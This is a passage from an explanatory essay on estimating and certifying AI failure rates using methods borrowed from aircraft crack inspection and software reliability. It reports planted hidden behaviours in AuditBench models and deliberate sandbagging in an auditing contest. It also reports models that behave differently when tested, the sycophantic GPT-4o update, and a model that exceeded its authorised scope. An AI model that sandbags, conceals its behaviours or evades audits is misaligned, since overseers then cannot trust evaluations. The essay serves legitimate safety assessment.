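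The curve has no clear point at which inspectors stop missing flaws, so engineers have to choose one. They usually take the flaw size that inspectors find 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence, and write it a90/95. The confidence level is included because the experiment used a limited number of flaws and could have turned out well by luck.

One way to demonstrate this figure is to give an inspector 29 cracks of the same size. Someone who finds only 90 per cent of such cracks has a 4.7 per cent chance of finding all 29 (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), so finding all 29 is enough. If the inspector misses one, the set must contain at least 46. According to AFGROW, NASA qualifies its vendors' inspections with cracks of a single size. The US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve, and the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) gives guidance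 on this.

As AFGROW emphasises, the crack that matters is still the largest one inspectors might miss, not the smallest they have found. The standards body ASTM (2023) warns that an inspection able to detect a flaw of one size may miss a larger one.

Even at the a90/95 size, inspectors may miss about one flaw in ten. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares this miss rate with the FAA's requirement that a catastrophic failure be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour. A single inspection may contribute only a factor of ten towards that target, and the rest has to come from design, materials and further inspections.

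A known detection rate also lets engineers estimate how many flaws remain. Shimizu and colleagues count each small flaw that inspectors find as 1/POD flaws, where POD is the probability of detecting a flaw of that size. If inspectors find three flaws of a size they detect 30 per cent of the time, there were probably about ten, and about seven remain. The method doesn't help when inspectors find nothing, because the estimate is then zero whatever the detection rate.

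### Models with planted flaws

AI researchers can run a similar experiment by training a hidden behaviour into a model and counting how often auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

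The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

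As with cracks, the detection rate depended on the flaw as well as the method. In conversation, the agent identified an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the rate to 22.3 per cent overall because it made them report faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

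Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest. If every audit with the best tool missed 42 per cent of flaws independently of the others, three audits would together miss only 7 per cent (0.42³ = 0.074). But an agent that has missed a kind of behaviour twice will probably miss it a third time. A certifier therefore needs a detection rate for each kind of flaw, and should base d on the kinds that auditors find least often.

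Human auditors have also struggled. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test to hide an ability. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of the same size tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three harmless models and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

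The auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers each time, but a different one. Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate a detection rate from one team and so few models. One success in two attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. For metal, an engineer needs at least 29 cracks to establish a single point on the detection curve.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into its model explicitly, and such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that arises during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Their agent also started with the information that each model had a planted behaviour, while a real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find or when to stop looking. In other cases planted flaws may be harder to find, because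 the team that prepared the sandbagging models was trying to defeat the auditors and nobody hides accidental flaws. An audit that fails to find planted flaws is probably too weak to certify anything, but one that finds them may still miss natural flaws.

### Testing below what a model can do

A developer can also underestimate a danger by testing a model with poor instructions, few tools or too little computing time. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. It matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where evaluators treat a low score as evidence of safety.

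The sandbagging contest showed by accident that ordinary tests can underestimate a model even when it isn't sandbagging. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also raised the scores of harmless models.

Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement* that an evaluation can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Even the format of a question can change the score. They suggest testing with a range of tools and resources, from minimal to maximal, to see how much the score depends on them. For a dangerous ability, the certifier should use the highest score that a serious effort can produce and record what that effort included. If users later find better ways to prompt the model, the recorded value of d is out of date.

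Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. For these models, good behaviour in a detectable test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, however many such tests the developer runs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

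The update had passed its release tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes standard sets of test questions, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, and a small user trial. The model generally did well on the test questions about behaviour, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

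All of these tests could have worked as designed. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so their probability of detecting sycophancy was close to zero, and ten times as many questions of the same kind would not have raised it. The user trial was misleading because people often enjoy agreement, so the flaw could improve the score. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believes this helped cause the problem by weakening another signal that had limited sycophancy. The same preference for pleasant answers thus affected both the training and the user trial that should have caught its effects.

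Only the experts' vague unease correctly suggested a problem. It is hard to know how much weight such impressions deserve, since a company that stopped every release that made a few testers uneasy would stop many good ones. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative. The new tests should catch another sycophantic update, but d is still unknown for flaws that nobody has thought of.

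### What a clean set of tests proves

If a test can recognise a flaw when it appears, the developer can calculate an upper limit on how often it appears. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the tests leave plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Any failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in n trials more than 95 per cent of the time, so a developer who sees none can rule out such a rate with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The same rule gives the 220 million miles that an automated fleet would need to drive without a death.

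| Clean, independent tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, with a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 0.003 (about one a year) |

If a system passes all 10,000 of its tests and then handles a million tasks a day, the test result is still consistent with as many as 300 failures a day. This is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. The certifier still has to use the limit, because the tests provide no grounds for assuming anything lower. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 470 failures a day.

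The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer makes 10,000 questions by rewording 100 situations, and the wording hardly affects the answer, the set provides little more information than 100 tests, and the limit is close to 3 per cent. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the person or program grading them recognises every failure. If the grader catches only a share s of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(n × s), so a grader who misses half of them doubles it to 6/n. Developers can measure s, the probability of detection, by mixing known failures into the results.

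### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Two papers in 1993 examined whether testing could show that software met aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, who wrote one of them, concluded that it could not. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the software, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

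Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to measure how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and project the trend forward, but Butler and Finelli found that this still required enormous amounts of testing. The second is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and assume that the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, they would both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But nobody can verify that independence without testing for the very rare joint failures. The same difficulty arises when several AI agents check one another's work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong rate of joint failure.

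Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined what past success allows us to predict. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, there is about an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. A record of 1,000 hours without failure is therefore almost no evidence that the program will run for a billion more. They also considered other evidence, including the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, and found that none of it came close to supporting such a prediction.

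Yet aircraft software has an excellent record. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify that software met its specification, even though the methods are mainly code reviews, automated analysis and testing. The failures came from what the specifications left out. So software can have a very low failure rate even if no test could demonstrate it. But engineers trust this software largely because they understand how it works, and they rarely have that understanding of a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that random testing and red teaming give very low confidence, and that critical systems need different methods, not just more effort with the same ones.

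AI developers have one advantage over the engineers of 1993, because many AI tests take seconds and can run in parallel. At a million tasks a day, a system that fails less than once a year has a failure rate below 1 in 365 million. Showing this requires about 1.1 billion tests without a failure. At one cent each, they would cost 11 million dollars, which a large company could afford. It would be harder to find a billion independent, realistic test questions and grade the answers. If each task takes an agent a full day, the tests would need about three million years of running time.

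### Forecasting failures from near misses

A clean test result may hide rare failures. For example, a model may refuse a question 999 times out of 1,000 and comply once, which gives the question an elicitation probability of 0.001. A test that asks each question only once will usually record a pass for this question.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that the tests have not yet produced. They estimate each test question's elicitation probability, by sampling many answers or by calculating it directly from the model, and then use only the ten highest. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one question in n exceeds. They find that the negative logarithm of Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

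Suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The next steps would take it to 2.67 and 1.78. The method would therefore predict that the most dangerous of 100,000 questions has a probability of 10^−1.78, or about 1.7 per cent, although the developer has tested only 1,000. (These numbers are invented.)

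In one set of trials, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. Of these forecasts, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions did so 72 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a large error by engineering standards, but such an estimate is much better than none.

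The forecast depends on the test questions coming from the same mix as real requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that mix changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest trials also covered far fewer requests than the billions a popular system receives.

The method also assumes that the model will give each answer with the same probability next month as today. These probabilities may change in an agent with memory, as they did in the coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes from its own work. A forecast based on the fresh agent would have relied on probabilities that no longer applied. The developer could measure the probabilities again on copies of the agent whose memories have already filled. A rise in the highest ones would be a failure precursor that the developer could see before any user received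 a harmful answer.

### Looking for failures where they are likely

Instead of waiting for rare failures to appear, a tester can concentrate on the conditions that produce them and correct for this afterwards. The technique is called importance sampling. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes its use for vehicles, drones and robots. A statistical model learns from early simulations where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions seems to lie. The tester runs more simulations near that boundary, but keeps some in ordinary conditions in case the statistical model has missed a danger. Each result then receives a weight:

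weight = (how often the condition occurs in real use) / (how often the tester chose it)

Suppose hard braking at short range makes up 1 in 1,000 driving situations, and a tester devotes half of 10,000 simulations to it. Each hard-braking failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of those 5,000 simulations fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000. If the 10,000 simulations had instead sampled situations as often as they occur in driving, the tester would have expected 0.2 failures and would probably have seen none.

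DNV describes tests on an adaptive cruise control system and a small drone, in which this method gave tighter limits on the failure rate than ordinary random sampling. It also says that, for the method to work, the simulator must behave enough like the real system and the tester must know how often each situation occurs in use.

For a language model, the simulator is less of a problem because the tester can run the model itself. Estimating the frequencies is harder. A tester can measure how often cars brake hard at short range, but few could say how often a user will ask an agent to repair a broken database while its backup is offline. The weight for such a test may be wrong by a factor of 100, and the estimate may be wrong by as much.

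When only the mix of situations changes, this method is easier to update than most. If hard braking becomes ten times as common, the tester multiplies the weights by ten and gets a new estimate (2 in 10,000) without running another simulation. But if the system itself changes, the old results no longer describe it. The region where failures are likely may also move, which would leave the tester concentrating on the wrong one.

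### Building confidence from safe operation

A developer can also release a system cautiously and use its record to justify wider use. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out how much confidence this provides, using automated vehicles as their example. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises their method as "confidence bootstrapping". The operator deploys the system in stages and, at each stage, claims only that it will probably run without failure for a limited period. This keeps exposure small while the evidence is weak.

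The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference. A certifier starts with a belief they can justify, such as a 50 per cent chance that a particular flaw is absent, and updates it as evidence arrives. They assume the least favourable possibility for everything they cannot justify. The table shows the resulting chance of getting through a coming period without a failure, assuming the least favourable failure rate if the flaw is present.

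| Initial belief that the flaw is absent | Confidence with no record of use | After clean use as long as the coming period | After clean use ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 48% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99.6% |

Confidence therefore depends on the initial belief and on the ratio of past use to future use, as *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also reports. After ten weeks without a failure, an operator can be much more confident about the next week than about the next ten. Extending use gradually keeps this ratio high, while moving from a thousand users to a million in one day sharply lowers it.

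Certifiers need the initial belief because, without it, more clean tests can eventually reduce their confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines an assessor who is not sure that the tests are independent. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, probably because a very long clean run begins to look like the same easy test repeated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this cannot happen if the assessor has some justified belief that the system contains no faults. Nobody could justify that belief about a large AI model as a whole, but certifiers might justify it about one specific harm, for example if the operator has given an agent no means of deleting files.

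Operational evidence also becomes weaker when the conditions of use change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an automated vehicle's record in one setting should count as evidence in another. In its example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new setting is no worse than the old one, because difficult situations make up 9 per cent of the new setting and 14 per cent of the old. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the vehicle is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9 per cent. More evidence from the old setting would barely help, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two settings are comparable.

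Growth is a more serious problem because it makes the future riskier than the past even when the setting stays the same. Suppose a flaw's failure rate starts at zero and rises steadily with an agent's age. The expected number of failures up to any age is then proportional to the square of that age, so the second month brings three times as many as the first. By the rule of three, a clean first month rules out a flaw expected to cause more than three failures in that month, but such a flaw could still cause nine in the second. An operator who treats the months as equivalent will therefore set the upper limit on expected failures too low, by a factor of three in the second month and 23 in the twelfth.

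Aircraft operators deal with ageing partly by watching their most heavily used aircraft, which reach each age before the others. An AI operator could similarly keep a few copies of an agent ahead of the rest in tasks completed and memory accumulated, and hold back the others until those copies had passed each stage safely. The leading copies would have to do the same kind of work as the rest, and there would have to be enough of them to reveal a problem that affects only some copies. If ten leading copies show no problem, the operator can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a problem that would affect about 26 per cent of copies or more (1 − 0.05^0.1 = 0.26).

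## Setting the limit, the safety margin and the date of the next evaluation

To issue a certificate with an expiry date, a certifier needs a failure limit, a safety margin and an estimate of flaw growth, as well as the upper bound from clean tests. For an AI system, somebody has to choose the failure limit.

When the harm can be measured in money, simple arithmetic is enough to set the limit L. Suppose a shop's agent handles 20,000 refund requests a month and can pay up to 50 dollars on each, and the owner will tolerate losing 1,000 dollars a month to wrong payments. Twenty wrong payments of 50 dollars would cost that much, so L is 20 in 20,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the number of requests doubles and the tolerated loss stays the same, L falls to 1 in 2,000.

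Companies that train the largest models cannot calculate a limit this way for the harms that worry them most. Nobody has agreed on a monetary value for the harm from a biological attack, and many uncertain steps lie between a model's answer and the attack. The companies therefore set most of their limits on capability, meaning what a model can do. They can measure this before release, and a model that can't help design a weapon won't do so however often people ask. But capability thresholds don't limit how often a model fails, so a model can stay below all of them while it makes more and more wrong payments.

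### Risk tiers and the safety margin in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose the values of their limits but prescribes the form. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers. They must define the tiers by capability, and may also use what a model tends to do or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk that the Code does not name, the developer may use other criteria.

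The scale must include a tier that none of the developer's models has reached. Otherwise, a model already in the top tier could become more capable without crossing another line and forcing a new decision. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The developer then applies these criteria with a safety margin that must allow for three sources of doubt. Each corresponds to part of the certifier's inequality, d + g × T < L.

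| What the margin must allow for | Examples in the Code | Where it enters the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the sources of risk | Capabilities that improve after the assessment | Growth, g × T |
| Weaknesses of the assessment | Under-elicitation, or a poor record of similar assessments | The flaw that tests missed, d |
| Failing safeguards | People or models that circumvent, switch off or subvert them | Both d and g |

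This is a good list, and it shows that the drafters meant acceptance to cover the future as well as the day of the tests. Measure 4.2 also requires developers to act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. But the Code only requires the margin to be "appropriate" and gives no number or method for setting it.

A developer could base at least part of its safety margin on its own record. Suppose that, within six months of release, users of its last three models had found ways to raise a dangerous test score by 20, 35 and 50 per cent (invented figures). A margin below 50 per cent would have been too small for one of those models. Three models are a small sample, so a careful developer would set the margin above 50 per cent.

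### Conditions that end the justification

Before release, the developer justifies its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to detail the safety margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, the developer must update the report, so the certificate can expire because of an event as well as on a date.

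Such conditions are useful only if somebody can check them. For the refund agent, the developer could list a refund limit above 50 dollars, more than 500 tasks since the operator last cleared the memory, a new tool, or more computing per task than in the tests. An operator can count or log all of these. A condition such as "if the risk increases materially" doesn't help, because checking it requires repeating the assessment.

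The deadlines depend on whether the developer planned the change. A developer that deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification must finish a full reassessment before offering the changed model. For unplanned changes, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of them. A flaw that grows unnoticed therefore triggers no deadline, apart from the six-monthly report where that applies.

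The Code also requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. Developers choose the triggers, such as elapsed time, computing used in training, wider user access or new tools, and must justify their choice in their frameworks. A developer that had measured the growth of flaws could include its calculation in that justification.

### What three developers measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) sets thresholds for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, the capacity for sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Most are verbal descriptions. For example, a model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. The threshold for automated research includes numbers. One way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace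 all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models, including old ones that have not changed. Between reports, it analyses a new public model if that model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A model that slowly became less safe over a year in service would not trigger this extra analysis.

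OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its *Preparedness Framework*, it promises measurable thresholds and commits not to deploy very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that High models need safeguards before deployment and Critical models need them during development. OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new data appear.

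Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, comes closest to growth-based assessment. It defines "critical capability levels" and sets a lower alert threshold for each, which a model should trigger if it might reach the critical level before the next evaluations. Under the 2024 version, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The 2025 revisions kept the alert thresholds but replaced these intervals with a promise of regular evaluation.

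| Developer | What the thresholds measure | Warning before the limit | What leads to another evaluation | Basis of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with weapons, capacity for sabotage, automated research | No numerical buffer since 2024 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; a much more capable new model | Judgement |
| OpenAI | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement | High, which lies below Critical | New evidence; updates to a model | Judgement |
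| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, including cyber and weapons | Alert threshold for each level | Regular evaluations; exceptional gains in capability | Meant to last until the next evaluation, but without a published calculation |

All three would detect a new model that can do much more than the last one. They are less suited to detecting a model whose behaviour gets worse in use while its capability stays the same.

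### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic once had a numerical margin that followed the same reasoning engineers use to space crack inspections. Its first policy, in 2023, called for evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and for tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that had just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next evaluation and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

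Nobody could show that a test gave a sixfold warning. In its online changelog, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. The company could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, and its policy now relies on arguments about each model's risk.

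Anthropic also extended the interval from three months to six for reassessing improvements made after training. It explained that the shorter schedule had forced staff to evaluate often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This reason is sensible if hurried tests miss more, because better tests reduce d. But the explanation includes no estimate of how much the risk could grow during the three extra months.

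A safety margin of any size can also be hard to verify once a model approaches the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By then the tests could hardly show how far below the threshold the model was.

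The gap is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and several frameworks have changed since. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

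Companies may also have a legal reason to keep their limits vague, because a precise limit is easier to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law SB-53 provides for fines of up to a million dollars each time a large developer violates its own framework.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Setting a limit also means deciding what happens when a system exceeds it. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without safeguards that kept their risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy, effective on 24 February, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

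The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their standard. A revision in April made explicit that Anthropic can also pause in other circumstances.

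GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Both points seem right. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure is weak evidence of safety, but people who acted on the old promises cannot undo their decisions.

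The change also matters to someone judging a certificate, because an acceptance criterion has to specify beforehand which findings lead to refusal. Outside the two situations, Anthropic could find that a model poses a high risk and still release it after weighing its benefits and the risks that other companies' models pose. It would have to acknowledge the absolute risk publicly, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve a decision that relied heavily on such comparisons. These checks are useful, but they do not set a failure limit.

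### OpenAI and the two Astra models

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a forthcoming model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from evaluations and expert judgement that it could not rule out Critical capability, so it applied stricter safeguards without waiting for proof. A certifier should treat d the same way.

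The response was less well prepared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, had criticized the framework for setting no level of assurance for safeguards and had noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) suggests that much of this work remained to be done. After the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold, defined new security requirements, and promised to revise the framework.

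OpenAI's next decision went further: it dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. The High and Critical levels do not measure this kind of failure, because it is a tendency rather than a capability. The decision shows that a developer can refuse to certify its own model, even at considerable cost. But without a published failure rate or limit, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to passing, or how much better its successor must be.

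On 28 September OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

A later proposal would give the industry shared limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare perplexity values and that the measure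 misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also cannot show whether a frozen model's flaws are growing in service, because the model's perplexity on a fixed text never changes.

### A worked interval

The next example is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe a real product. The shop's refund agent has passed 10,000 independent, realistic tests without a wrong payment. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is 1 in 1,000. Suppose that the rate doubles every τ months as the agent's memory fills. (The Greek letter tau keeps the doubling time apart from the evaluation interval, T.)

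In the worst case that the tests allow, the rate after t months is 0.0003 × 2^(t/τ). It reaches the limit when 2^(t/τ) = 0.001/0.0003 = 3.33, so

t = τ × log₂(3.33) = 1.74τ

If the certifier follows the aircraft engineers' rule and evaluates again at half this life, the interval is 0.87τ. By then the rate would have risen to about 5.5 in 10,000. A second set of 10,000 tests would produce five or six failures on average, with about a 0.4 per cent chance of none, so it would almost certainly reveal the growth while the rate was still below the limit.

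If the developer runs ten times as many tests and all are clean, the bound falls to 3 in 100,000 and the life rises to 5.06τ. The interval is then 2.5τ, less than three times its previous length.

| Doubling time τ | Limit reached after 10,000 clean tests | Interval after 10,000 clean tests | Interval after 100,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 0.87 months (26 days) | 2.5 months |
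| 3 months | 5.2 months | 2.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 6 months | 10.4 months | 5.2 months | 15.2 months |

Under exponential growth, the interval increases logarithmically with the number of clean tests, so each tenfold increase in tests adds the same 1.66τ. Doubling the first interval takes about 33,000 tests, doubling it again takes 370,000, and a third doubling takes 46 million.

The certifier will rarely know τ. If they know only that it lies between one month and six, the interval after 10,000 tests could be anything from 26 days to just over five months. Assuming the middle value of 3.5 months gives an interval of three months. If τ is really one month, the agent will pass the limit after seven weeks and be failing at about 2.5 times the limit by the next evaluation. If every value between one and six months is equally likely, the agent will pass the limit within the three-month interval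 in 15 per cent of cases. If the certifier had assumed six months and the true value was one, the failure rate would reach 11 times the limit by the next evaluation.

The safe choice is to assume the shortest plausible doubling time, which gives an interval of 26 days. A trial on copies with well-filled memories might rule out any doubling time below two months, which would double the interval. Another 23,000 clean tests on fresh copies would also double it, but doubling it again would require far more tests. The developer should therefore soon switch from testing fresh copies to measuring growth.

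The same calculation can give the margin that a fixed schedule requires. A developer who wants to evaluate every six months, at half the calculated life, needs a life of twelve months. If τ is six months, the failure rate can double twice in those twelve months, so the accepted level must be a quarter of the limit. Showing this takes 12,000 clean tests. If τ is three months, it takes 48,000. If τ is one month, the rate can double twelve times, and the developer needs a margin of 4,096 and about 12 million clean tests. A six-month schedule may therefore be cautious or reckless, depending on the system's τ.

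All these figures assume a rate that is already above zero and doubles steadily. They do not cover a flaw that is absent on the day of the tests and appears later, or one whose rate jumps when someone publishes an attack. The figures would also differ if the rate rose by a fixed amount g each month. It would then reach the limit L within L/g months even from zero, and the first 10,000 clean tests would already secure 70 per cent of that time.

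### Trends across models

Researchers often plot the abilities of successive AI models and estimate how quickly they double. This doubling time describes change across different models with different weights. It is not a value for τ, because a certificate concerns one system in service. If a developer freezes a model today, it does not become more capable when more capable models are released next year.

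A deployed system's failure rate can grow faster or slower than the capabilities of new models. A deployed agent's memory could double its failure rate in a week, while the capabilities of new models take months to double. A more capable model may also make fewer mistakes than its predecessor, so failure rates need not rise with capability.

Capability trends help answer other questions. A developer can use them to estimate when a future model will reach the next risk tier, as the Code requires, or to decide how often to test a model during training. Anthropic's old fourfold interval served the second purpose. The trends can also be used to estimate how soon attackers will have better tools to use against an old model. Those tools could be a reason to shorten the model's certificate, but the certifier would have to measure how the model performs against them.

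### Freezing the system

A certifier who does not know how fast flaws grow can try to stop the growth. The operator freezes the weights, the surrounding software, the tools and the permissions, and starts each task with an empty memory. The tested system is then the same as the one people use, so the certifier does not need a growth law for its state. An auditor can check this easily by comparing version numbers and settings.

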